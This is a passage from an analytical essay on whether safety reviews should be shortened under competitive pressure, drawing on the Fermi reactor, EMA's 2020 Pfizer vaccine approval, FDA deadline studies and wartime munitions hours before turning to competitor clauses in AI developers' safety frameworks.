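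The law gave the committee no power to block a licence. Holifield proposed that an adverse report should prevent the commission from issuing one, but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea. Publishing the reports made it embarrassing for the commission to overrule the experts, but only if someone outside the commission was willing to complain.

Nobody knew how likely a reactor accident was. In a study prepared for the debate, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident they considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, more than twelve times what the law and the insurers would cover. The experts willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor, but the study acknowledged that these guesses had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Congress passed the bill on a voice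 vote, and the House barely kept a quorum.

### The courts and the meltdown

The commission confirmed the Detroit permit in December 1958 and again the following May. The unions argued that so much money would create irresistible pressure to let the reactor run. The commissioners replied that the company had taken the risk knowingly, and called the idea of any such pressure "quite absurd".

In June 1960 an appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal, because the commission had to be as sure about safety before construction as before operation. A year later the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling, seven to two. The majority, which did not decide whether the reactor was safe, found that Congress had intended a step-by-step process and refused to assume that the commission would abuse its powers when deciding on the operating licence.

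Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". His worry was sensible, and the history of the case partly supports it. Construction continued through almost five years of argument, so by the time the judges ruled, they were deciding what to do with a largely built reactor.

However, the commission kept control of the second step. The company had hoped to start in 1959 or 1960, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) shows that in October 1962 the committee was still considering an application for just one megawatt of heat. The reactor first ran in 1963. The second Idaho reactor did not generate electricity until 1964, so waiting for its results before building near Detroit would have delayed the project by several years,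 which the early permit avoided.

On 5 October 1966 some of the fuel in the Enrico Fermi 1 reactor melted. A loose piece of zirconium had blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Engineers had added the zirconium late in construction as extra protection in case of a meltdown. Nobody was hurt, and very little radioactive material escaped from the building. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) reviewed the plans for a restart. The reactor ran again in 1970 and closed for good in 1972, having produced very little electricity.

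The accident bore out only some of the 1956 committee's concerns. Its members had worried most about a core that would react faster as it heated, and that did not happen. Brooks's warning about a surprise in some trivial detail was accurate, but a prototype might not have revealed a fault in a part that engineers added later to a different reactor. The containment building worked. The company and the commission took a gamble that lost them the reactor but did not harm the public.

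### How far ahead were the rivals?

The case for haste depends on the rival being close enough to win if the lab waits.

The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. The army sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing troops to find out how far the German bomb programme had got. In Strasbourg, in late November and December 1944, the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist, which showed that Germany was not close to making a bomb.

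Hanford began dissolving its first fuel at the end of that December, so nearly all of its wartime iodine escaped after American intelligence had good evidence that Germany, the original rival, was not competing to build a bomb. Most people at Hanford did not know this because the finding was secret. Groves knew, and the work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb effort. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

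The United States was still at war with Japan, and a weapon that might end the war sooner was a serious reason to continue. But the project had been started for a different reason, and nobody seems to have reconsidered whether the new one justified the same cooling times. A joint lab could behave in the same way if the rival's announcement turned out to be false, because its members would by then have a schedule, a budget and other uses for the model.

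The "missile gap" lasted longer. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The US Air Force gave the highest figures, while the army and navy gave much lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States already had more, but it still went on to build a thousand of its new Minuteman missiles.

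The missile gap was about weapons budgets more than safety rules, but it is still a useful warning about the ten signatures. The services that agreed on the danger had access to much the same evidence, and some stood to gain from the highest estimate. Correcting the mistake took about four years and a new kind of satellite. A joint lab deciding whether to cut a six-month test would have neither that much time nor a comparable new source of evidence.

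Alarm about a rival can also be justified. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one in August 1949. A safety authority that dismissed every claim about a rival as exaggerated would have been badly wrong that summer.

The fear of British nuclear power was also partly justified. Britain opened its first large nuclear power station, Calder Hall, in October 1956, more than a year before the first comparable American plant started up. But Calder Hall's main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons, and it had no bearing on whether a fast breeder near Detroit would be safe. Britain built its own experimental fast breeder at Dounreay, on the remote north coast of Scotland. American companies later sold reactors around the world, so coming second was not the disastrous defeat Gore had predicted.

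### The shortcuts nobody wrote about

These cases are a poor guide to how often haste causes harm. Historians wrote about Windscale because it burned and about the Fermi reactor because unions took it to court. They had much less reason to write about shortened reviews that had no consequences.

Accident inquiries can make safety shortcuts look more dangerous than they were, because they leave out the shortcuts that did no visible harm. Suppose that nuclear agencies took 100 shortcuts between 1944 and 1966, each with a 3 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. About three would have caused one, but someone who read only the inquiries would find a shortcut behind every accident and might conclude that shortcuts nearly always cause accidents.

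Some of the harmless decisions do appear in the record by chance. Before the Detroit permit, the commission issued two others for power reactors under the same quick, private procedure, and neither caused an uproar. Those reactors used ordinary water and were much better understood, so the procedure may have been adequate for them. Windscale's first pile also ran for seven years with its trimmed fins.

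Secrecy can also hide harm. The public did not learn of the Green Run for more than 36 years, and then only because people asked for the documents. Even with the documents, a doctor cannot tell whether iodine from Hanford caused a particular patient's thyroid cancer, since the same cancer occurs without it. Small risks spread over many people can therefore cause deaths that no inquiry counts.

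## The European Medicines Agency and the vaccine approvals of December 2020

In late 2020, Britain and the United States began giving people the Covid-19 vaccine from the American company Pfizer and the German company BioNTech while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was still reviewing it. This led the European governments that shared the agency to put pressure on it. The EMA is probably the closest existing body to a joint lab's safety authority. Thieves stole and published some of its emails, so anyone can read what its officials thought about the pressure at the time.

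### Who assesses and who authorises

The agency recommends medicines but does not authorise them. Experts from national regulators assess each application, and two of them, the rapporteurs, lead the work. Specialist groups check side effects and manufacturing quality. A committee for human medicines, with members from every EU country, then decides whether to recommend the product. According to *Fragen und Antworten* ("Questions and Answers", 2020) by the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Commission then consults the member states and can authorise the vaccine for the whole EU if a qualified majority of them agrees.

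The member states therefore take part twice, first through scientists on the committee and then when their governments vote. A joint lab could easily end up with the same arrangement, since its members would probably nominate the safety authority's experts.

An assessment normally takes up to 210 working days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's vaccine regulator. For Covid vaccines the agency used a rolling review, in which assessors read each set of data as it arrives instead of waiting for a complete application. It started one for the Pfizer vaccine on 6 October.

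### A date before there was an application

On 19 November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the Pfizer vaccine and another from the American company Moderna could be approved "as early as the second half of December" if all went smoothly (Euronews, 2020). EU countries could then start vaccinating at about the same time as the United States. The Journal quoted her attributing the date to the agency ("EMA tells us"), so it may not have been her own estimate.

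It was still early to name a date. EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021), which uses the vaccine's brand name, shows that the first assessment of the vaccine's manufacturing quality was circulated to the committee that same day. BioNTech did not formally apply until 30 November.

Patnaik and Hordijk (2021), in *The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks*, describe an email of 19 November about a phone call with a European commissioner. The official who wrote it called the atmosphere "rather tense" and "at times even a bit unpleasant", and took this as a hint of what would happen if the agency did not meet the Commission's expectations, realistic or not. The official thought the Commission would not accept being even several weeks behind the British and American regulators, because of the "political fall-out". NL Times' *EMA pressured to approve first Covid vaccine quickly*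 identifies the writer as Noel Wathion, the agency's deputy director.

In the same email, the sender imagined the agency in the middle of a storm and asked, "Whose support can we then rely on?" A joint lab's safety authority would have to ask the same question when it received the letter with ten signatures.

Other emails are calmer. On 20 November an official noted that von der Leyen had now named two vaccines, although "there are still issues with both". Two days later an official told Commission staff that the agency was speeding up everything it could but had to keep its scientific review robust.

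### Broken strands

The most serious issue with the Pfizer vaccine concerned its active ingredient, messenger RNA (mRNA), a long molecule that carries instructions for making one of the coronavirus's proteins. Human cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. An mRNA strand missing one end usually produces no useful protein.

In the batches that volunteers had received in the trials, 69 to 81 per cent of the mRNA was intact. Patnaik and Hordijk report that early batches from the new large-scale process averaged 59 per cent, with some as low as 51. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an investigation in the medical journal The BMJ, cites an email of 23 November that put the figures at about 78 per cent for the trial batches and 55 per cent for the new ones.

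Each dose contains 30 micrograms of mRNA. At 75 per cent integrity, the middle of the trial range, 22.5 micrograms are intact, while at 59 per cent only 17.7 are. An early commercial dose would therefore have contained about a fifth less of the working ingredient than a mid-range trial dose.

Nobody at the agency knew whether this mattered. Volunteers in the trials had received the better batches, so a weaker dose might protect people less well, and the broken strands might conceivably make unintended proteins. Steve Pascolo, an mRNA researcher in Zurich, later told Patnaik and Hordijk that he saw no serious problem, since people in early trials had responded to a single microgram. But the agency wanted evidence from the company and raised major objections, which a company normally has to resolve before approval.

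The share of intact mRNA had fallen because two of RNA's chemical building blocks could run short at large scale, although the company had believed it was adding more than enough of both. When it added more, the share rose close to the trial level. An email of 25 November put the latest batches at around 70 to 75 per cent intact. The company had therefore largely fixed the worst problem before it formally applied, although the agency's final report still described the broken strands as "poorly characterised".

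### From 29 December to 21 December

On 1 December the agency announced that its committee would finish evaluating the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine by 29 December. FAMHP, the Belgian regulator, described this as the latest date for a decision, assuming the data were good enough. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December and the United States on 11 December (Oakes, 2020, *Despite data breach, CHMP set to consider Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine*).

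At first the EU publicly defended the wait. On 3 December a spokesman said, "This is not a football competition" (Research Professional News, *EU drugs regulator stands by its procedure*). In late November Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, had also argued for careful testing (DW, *EU set to approve COVID vaccine by Christmas*, 2020).

This patience did not last. The National's *European Medicines Agency faces pressure to approve EU Covid-19 vaccine* (2020) describes growing calls for speed. On 4 December the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said that Brexit had made Britain "more able to take action". At an EU summit the following week, the Polish prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, urged the agency to bring its decision forward and said several other leaders had backed him. By 15 December Spahn was calling for approval before Christmas, and his Italian counterpart hoped for an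 early decision. That day the agency moved its meeting to 21 December.

Spahn changed his mind within about three weeks. The vaccine and the evidence about it had improved a little in that time, but the bigger change was that people in Britain and America were getting the vaccine, which was invented in Germany, while Germans could not.

### Politics or data?

The agency explained that it had new data. EMA's *Update on assessment of the BioNTech and Pfizer BNT162b2 vaccine* (2020) said the company had sent additional information that the committee had requested on the evening of 14 December. The committee would now meet on 21 December "to conclude if possible" and keep the 29th in reserve. Citeline's *Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Wins EU Approval* reported that the agency also denied any outside pressure to speed up.

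This is partly credible, because the committee could not have finished without the data and 29 December had always been the latest planned date. But the agency announced the new date less than a day after the data arrived. The rapporteurs did not circulate their first assessments of the full application until 16 December, so the agency picked the date before most of the committee could have read them.

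Spahn's remarks make the purely technical explanation harder to believe. *EU regulators move up Pfizer vaccine assessment to Dec. 21* (Grieshaber and Jordans, 2020) reports that the Associated Press asked him whether he had direct confirmation that approval would come by 23 December. He said he had, "otherwise I wouldn't have said that". The committee was not due to vote for another six days. Spahn may have been exaggerating, or treating a planned timetable as a result, but a minister should not talk about an independent review this way.

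Both explanations are probably partly right. The new data made an earlier meeting possible, and the governments gave the agency a strong reason to hold it at the first opportunity. Nobody can tell when the committee would have met without pressure from the governments. The Moderna vaccine doesn't settle the matter. When the agency moved the Pfizer meeting, it left the Moderna meeting at 12 January, but it recommended the Moderna vaccine on 6 January. It may have set cautious dates and then beaten them, or it may still have been under pressure.

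The emails are better evidence of pressure than the dates, but they came from thieves who wanted to damage the agency. The emails appeared on hackers' forums on 13 January 2021, in a collection whose titles accused Pfizer of fraud. EMA warned two days later that the thieves had manipulated some of the correspondence. On 25 January it clarified that "individual emails are authentic", but that the thieves had selected and combined messages from different people and added titles.

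The tense phone call therefore probably took place much as the email describes. But anyone trying to discredit a regulator would publish its most anxious emails and leave out the dull ones, so the collection is a poor guide to how the Commission usually treated the agency. The Commission denied any political interference.

### What the agency refused to give up

The agency brought the meeting forward by eight days, but there is little sign that it waived any evidence to meet the new date. Inspectors reported on two American sites on 15 December. The quality experts held three extra online meetings that week, and at one of them the company answered questions about its data orally. The safety committee gave its advice on 18 December.

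The best sign of the agency's independence is its refusal to make a small change to the vaccine's instructions. The company wanted them to state that each vial could yield up to six doses instead of five, which would have provided a fifth more doses from the same scarce supply. Every government in Europe would have welcomed this, but the agency said no because the company had no data showing that staff could reliably get six doses out. It told the company to apply again with evidence.

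The agency accepted less evidence than it would have wanted in a normal year. It had a summary report on only one full-scale batch made to show that the finished vaccine could be produced consistently. The trials had tested vaccine from the older, smaller-scale process, so the committee had to infer from chemical and biological similarities that the new doses would work equally well.

EMA dealt with the gaps by giving the company five legal obligations to supply more data, with final deadlines in March or July 2021 and monthly progress reports on the broken strands. It also let American laboratories do some of the batch testing, under an exemption that ended on 31 August 2021. The authorisation lasted one year, and EMA's *Assessment report on the annual renewal of the conditional marketing authorisation* covered the obligations again. Roosevelt's suspension of the load lines had no such dates,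 which is one reason it could run for more than four years without a review.

EU law had provided for this kind of conditional authorisation since 2006. Lawmakers had decided in calmer times which evidence could arrive late and what a company would have to do in return, so the agency could answer demands for speed by pointing to a fast procedure it was already using. Late evidence may be less useful for AI. A bad result in March could still change the next batch of vaccine, but by then a joint lab's researchers might have let a faulty model write their software for three months.

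Officials saved far more time on administration than on scientific review. Bringing the committee meeting forward saved eight days, while faster authorisation by the Commission saved more than two months. The Commission takes an average of 67 days to authorise a medicine after a recommendation, including 22 days to consult the member states. In December it planned to take three days and finished within hours.

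The European Commission's *Distribution of vaccines prior to authorisation* explains another way to save time. Countries could store doses in quarantine before approval, as long as they destroyed any that did not meet the final specifications. A joint lab could similarly prepare computers and train staff during a six-month test, so researchers could start work the day it ended.

The agency was also lucky, because the company fixed the RNA problem in time. If the newest batches had still been at 55 per cent on 20 December, withholding approval would have meant disappointing several governments a few days before Christmas, and nobody knows whether the committee would have done it. One approval also can't show whether hurried reviews miss more problems on average, because that would take statistics on many reviews.

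### A way out that was also a threat

Any EU government could have given its citizens the vaccine without waiting for the agency. Article 5(2) of the EU's main medicines directive lets a member state temporarily permit an unauthorised product in an emergency. The state decides how much evidence it needs and takes sole responsibility, and the permission applies only on its territory. If it recommends the product, it must free the manufacturer from civil liability.

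Britain used this power. It had left the EU in January 2020, but the agency still handled its Covid vaccine licensing until the end of the year. In October, Taylor (2020) pointed out in *Euro Roundup* that Britain could authorise a vaccine temporarily in the meantime, as could the 27 EU members. The British regulator acted under a national rule from 2012, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. Orbán was wrong to credit Brexit, because Hungary could have done the same.

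The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Authorisation of a COVID-19 Vaccine in the UK* explains that the German government also had its own legal basis for using an unauthorised vaccine, provided the institute found that its quality was sound and its benefits outweighed its risks. Germany chose the European procedure instead, which all 27 governments had agreed to follow together, and all of them waited for the agency's decision on the Pfizer vaccine.

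National governments could issue their own emergency authorisations, which took some of the pressure off the agency. It never had to choose between making every country wait and lowering its standard for all of them, because a government unwilling to wait could act alone. When the head of Germany's hospital association demanded an emergency authorisation in mid-December, the German government could itself have issued one for Germany.

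The same powers made it risky for the agency to be late. If a few large countries had gone ahead alone, others would have come under pressure to follow, and the joint review would have mattered much less. Patnaik and Hordijk write that the Commission wanted to avoid separate national emergency permits. They do not report that any government threatened to issue one, but no government needed to, since everyone involved knew the law allowed it.

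The agency kept its procedure through December, but the argument over it continued. Early in 2021, amid criticism of Europe's slow vaccinations, the Commission began to consider an EU-wide emergency authorisation, according to Citeline's *Coronavirus Notebook*.

A joint lab could not safely let its members use an AI model before its safety authority had finished reviewing it, as EU countries could with a vaccine under review by the Agency. A country that used a vaccine early mainly put its own people at risk, and they could refuse the injection, whereas a member that used an undertested model early could harm people in every other country.

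### Friendly outsiders and visible deaths

The regulators that approved the vaccine first were colleagues of the European agency. The agency talked to the American regulator every day, and the two worked with Canada's regulator to align their requirements for intact mRNA. Britain and the United States had examined the same vaccine, so their approvals were real evidence that it was safe enough to use, whereas a rival programme's announcement is no evidence about the joint lab's own model.

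Waiting also did obvious harm. Germany reported 500 new Covid deaths on 15 December alone. If a country vaccinated a million people over 80 eight days sooner, when Covid was killing one in 2,000 of them each week, and the vaccine prevented 90 per cent of those deaths once it took effect, the country would save about 500 lives. The figures in this example are invented but plausible for that winter.

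Peter Liese, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that a few weeks would make little difference to the course of the pandemic. He was probably right, since Germany expected only three to four million doses in January and production problems soon caused shortages across Europe, but the first doses could still save people in nursing homes. The governments had a much stronger case for hurrying than the joint lab's members would. They could count the deaths from the disease, while the lab's members would be relying on a rival's claim that nobody could check.

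The pressure was not unanimous either. According to news reports, it came from Hungary, Poland, Germany, Italy and Morawiecki's unnamed supporters, but the other governments may have been content to wait. Liese wanted the EU to keep to its procedure. Yannis Natsis, whose health organisation had a seat on the agency's board, warned ministers to be careful about the expectations they raised. The agency therefore had some of the support its deputy director had feared it would lack.

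The agency's supporters had few specifics to defend it with, because its questions about broken mRNA stayed secret until the thieves published them. The American regulator, which President Trump had pressed much more openly, broadcast its review meeting live. If Liese had known in early December that some batches had fallen to 51 per cent intact mRNA, he could have given voters a concrete reason for the extra weeks. Opponents of vaccination would have used the number too, but they got it anyway in January, when the thieves published it under titles of their own.

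## Statistical studies of hurried approvals and relaxed work rules

The European vote on the Pfizer vaccine was a single hurried decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved hundreds of new drugs under deadlines, so researchers can compare those approved just before the deadline with the rest and see which caused more problems later. Economists have also studied how output changed when Britain suspended its limits on working hours in the First World War, which helps in judging whether relaxing a safety rule gains as much as people hope.

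### Approvals just before a deadline

Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge companies fees, and in return the agency had to finish nine in ten reviews on time. It had six months for priority drugs, which treat conditions with no satisfactory therapy or clearly improve on existing therapies, and 12 months for other drugs, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997. If the agency missed these targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

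In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a congressional deadline than among those that got more time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple disputed the data on the FDA's behalf in the journal that published the study.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, revisited the question with a longer run of drugs. They first showed that the deadlines changed the agency's timing. Among priority drugs still under review, approval became about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, then much less likely once the deadline passed. Before the deadlines, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

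They then compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest of the 337 drugs it approved between 1993 and 2007. They allowed for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and its priority status. A boxed warning, the first event in the table, is a prominent safety warning on a drug's label. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

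| Later event | Odds for last-minute drugs compared with others | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The range for withdrawals is very wide because withdrawals are rare. If 3 in 100 other drugs were withdrawn, the central estimate implies about 18 in 100 for last-minute drugs, but the true figure could be from about 4 to 50. The study is decent evidence that last-minute approvals are riskier, but it is a very poor guide to how much riskier they are.

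Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a "rush to finalize drug labels". The agency also took fewer drugs to its advisory committees after the deadlines took effect. A late boxed warning may therefore be one that officials would have put on the label at the start if they had been less rushed.

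A drug may also reach its deadline because something about it worried the reviewers, and such a drug might have caused trouble however long they took. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching last-minute drugs with similar ones. The pattern remained, but they accept that they cannot rule out hidden differences.

FDA officials later analysed more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not predict withdrawals or new boxed warnings (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials*). The officials were judging their own agency's work, and with only 11 withdrawals they could easily have missed a real difference. But Carpenter and colleagues also had few bad outcomes to study, so their critics have a point too.

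A review can be quick without being rushed. Allowing for other differences, new treatments approved in the United States near a deadline later had almost twice as many safety events as others, while those that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as the rest. Some drugs probably get through quickly because reviewers find little to question. A joint lab's safety authority could likewise approve a harmless model early without lowering its standard, as long as the reason for the early approval was the model's results and not the rival's announcement.

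### Busy Decembers

Regulators also hurry when no law requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers about 8,000 approvals since 1980 from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 per cent of the American approvals and 21 per cent of the others, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also clustered in the last ten days of each month.

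The rise in approvals before holidays is the most convincing evidence. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while approvals elsewhere showed no similar rise, and approvals in the three Asian countries rose before Lunar New Year. Cohen and colleagues think officials simply want to finish pending work. They know of no regulator with a formal year-end quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

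Drugs that regulators approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects in both the United States and the EU, although the American figure narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance when all controls are included. The excess was larger for especially busy Decembers. Drugs whose deadline fell in December had no more adverse effects than others, which is evidence against the possibility that companies were saving their weakest drugs for a distracted reviewer. The drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others. Hasty decisions are therefore a better explanation for the excess than weaker drugs.

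Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimated the number of deaths. American and European regulators approved about 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved in another month typically had about 1,200 reports. If the December drugs each had 20 per cent more, that would be about 18,500 extra reports a year. Roughly 7.6 per cent of American reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions raise the total to 9,000.

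I would not put much weight on either number.

 A report records somebody's suspicion, not a proven cause, and many harmful reactions never produce one.

As a remedy, they suggest reviewing the approvals from a busy period again in early January. A joint lab could do the same with an approval it granted during an alarm, as long as researchers waited for the second review before using the model.

### What the patients gained

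Faster reviews also did a lot of good. The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News, so patients got new drugs more than a year sooner. The deadlines were only part of the reason, because the fees also paid for more reviewers.

If a drug saves 600 lives a year, getting it 14 months sooner saves 700. If the rush also adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a withdrawal, it causes more deaths than it prevents only if a drug kills more than about 4,700 people before the FDA withdraws it. Carpenter and colleagues linked each withdrawal to nearly 30,000 extra reports of deaths, but nobody knows how many of those people the drug killed. Both Carpenter and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the deadlines did more good than harm. Cohen and colleagues add that hasty approvals could help if regulators are normally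 too cautious.

The ten signatories of the letter are asking for something more drastic than a faster review. An FDA reviewer working to a deadline still has the results of trials that typically took five to ten years, whereas the safety authority would lose the four months of watching the model work. Accelerated approval is a closer parallel, because the FDA lets a drug for a serious illness onto the market on early signs of benefit and requires studies to confirm them afterwards. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* cites earlier research in which drugs from the FDA's faster routes more often needed safety action later.

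Those drugs also tend to treat sicker people, for whom doctors accept more risk. The FDA officials gave this explanation for their finding that priority drugs were three and a half times as likely to get a later boxed warning. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, found that priority review was associated with more serious safety events in a simple comparison. In a fuller analysis, these events were instead associated with long-term use and a boxed warning at approval.

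Drug statistics are a poor guide to disasters too rare to appear in them. If none of 300 hurried approvals ended in a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 1 per cent per approval. At that level of risk, a lab that approved ten models a year would have an almost one in ten chance of a catastrophe each year. The FDA can also add a warning or withdraw a drug when problems appear, typically about four years after approval, whereas a joint lab might not get the opportunity to correct a mistake.

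### Longer weeks in the munitions factories

When war broke out in 1914, the British government suspended the rules on working hours in factories making war supplies. According to Pencavel's *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week, and a few worked more than 100. Sunday work came back, and women could work at night again. The army needed shells, and it seemed obvious that longer weeks would produce more of them.

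The Ministry of Munitions set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee in September 1915 to look into the doubts. Its first report, read out in the House of Lords the following March, found that factories could not keep up maximum output without "a weekly period of rest" (Hansard, 1916). In January 1916 the committee recommended average limits of 65 to 67 hours for men and 60 for women, boys and girls. It expected total output, not just output per hour, to hold up. It also concluded that seven days' labour produced only six days' output.

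The government restored the limits slowly and in part. In September 1916 it issued an order based on the recommendations. At the Vickers works in Erith, where women had gone from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts, the ministry kept the long shifts but cut the week to 57 hours by day and 54 by night (Hansard, 1916). The Health of Munition Workers Committee soon decided that its own limits were too high, and its *Final report* (1918) called for still shorter hours. In late November 1917 the ministry had still not begun a promised trial of shorter weeks in a few factories (Hansard, 1917).

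Pencavel reanalysed the committee's figures, which Horace Vernon, a physiologist, had collected mostly in 1916. They cover 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers, with weeks as short as 24 hours and as long as 72.5. Up to about 49 hours, output rose in proportion to time worked. Beyond that each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Pencavel's estimates imply roughly these weekly figures, with output as an index:

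| Hours a week | Output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,500 | 130 |
| 60 | 7,200 | 120 |
| 70 | 7,000 | 100 |

Lengthening the week from 50 hours to 70 added 40 per cent to working time but only about 8 per cent to output. The last ten hours added nothing to output or slightly reduced it. Hours could be cut without losing output, as the committee hoped, only when the week was very long. Cutting it from 60 hours to 50 would have reduced shell production by about a tenth.

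Much of the harm to output came from losing the day off. For the same number of hours, a week with Sunday work produced about 10 per cent less, and once Pencavel counts Sundays separately, the peak in output moves to about 68 hours. Based on the coefficients in the working paper, a 70-hour week with Sunday work produced roughly a tenth more than a 48-hour week without it, although Pencavel claims that the shorter week produced slightly more.

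Evidence from elsewhere is thin but points the same way. The Medical Research Committee compared more than 1,500 hourly records from before and after a cut in some munition workers' hours, and found a small rise in hourly output that it thought too large to be due to chance. Among 43 women who did heavy work on shells, output rose in line with hours, but most of them worked fewer than 48 hours a week. Workers who fell ill from long hours dropped out of the figures, so the figures may understate the effect of fatigue.

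These workers were racing an adversary, but their output does not measure how useful the extra shells were, since another 8 per cent might have decided a battle or sat unused in a depot.

The munitions figures also cannot show how much time a shorter test would save, because skipping a test doesn't tire anybody. They are more relevant to a tempting compromise: keeping every test but having the testers work 70-hour weeks to finish sooner. If the testers tired as the munitions workers did, moving from 50 hours to 70 would shorten a 26-week test to about 24 weeks, not the 18 or 19 expected if output rose in proportion to hours. Observations that need calendar time would not speed up at all. Hiring more testers would avoid the fatigue. In one of Vernon's workshops, newcomers produced about as much as experienced workers, but testing a frontier model probably takes longer to learn than turning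 a fuse.

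## How AI developers and governments now adjust safety rules to competitors

Several AI developers have written down in advance how a competitor's progress may loosen their own safety rules, whereas Britain relaxed its factory rules only after the war had begun. These competitor clauses are part of the developers' safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do before it trains or releases a dangerous model. A competitor clause allows safety requirements to be lowered, or makes them no longer binding, because of what a competitor does. If states ever drafted a statute for a joint lab, their lawyers would probably start from these frameworks, and some member states would want to copy the competitor clauses too.

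### Six frameworks out of thirteen

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for GovAI, a research centre in London, reviews AI developers' safety frameworks. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account, some explicitly and some only by implication.

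The clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk. A model's absolute risk is all the harm it might do, while its marginal risk is the harm it adds to some baseline. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon adds a great deal of danger compared with a world without AI, but it may add very little if a competitor already gives away a model that can do the same.

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is usually a sensible measure, partly because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. They object to using a competitor as the baseline, which other industries seldom do. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones, but it works to stop standards from falling. An airline could hardly persuade its regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

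OpenAI wrote the most carefully hedged of the six provisions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards in one area of danger if another developer builds or releases a system with similarly dangerous abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

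That last condition sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's blocked 20 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 21 per cent and still be more protective than the competitor. Only its own judgement about overall risk would stop it from going that far. Nobody outside the company has a vote on the decision. An internal group of company leaders makes a recommendation, senior leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

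The framework also takes competitors into account when the internal group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. OpenAI attaches none of the clause's conditions to this step, so a competitor's carelessness could count in favour of a release without any public announcement. It is unclear how much weight the group would give it.

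Meta's definition of danger includes a comparison with other models. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if some catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies adopted that test and released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could conclude that its own model was not critical because the other's existed. Microsoft and Amazon use vaguer comparisons. Microsoft compares its models with what is already available, including models whose weights anyone can download, and Amazon asks whether a model gives more help than existing tools such as internet search.

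In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". That September it removed this line, which had the broadest wording, but kept much of the idea. As Williams and colleagues point out, the September version still allows DeepMind to adjust its security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, and it describes the recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

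The case for adjusting safety rules to competitors is most convincing for security. If anyone can already download a competitor's equally capable model, expensive protection for DeepMind's own weights does little to stop a thief from getting the same capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to accept this argument for security when the comparison is with open models, but it is less clear about other safeguards.

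### What a developer would have to know

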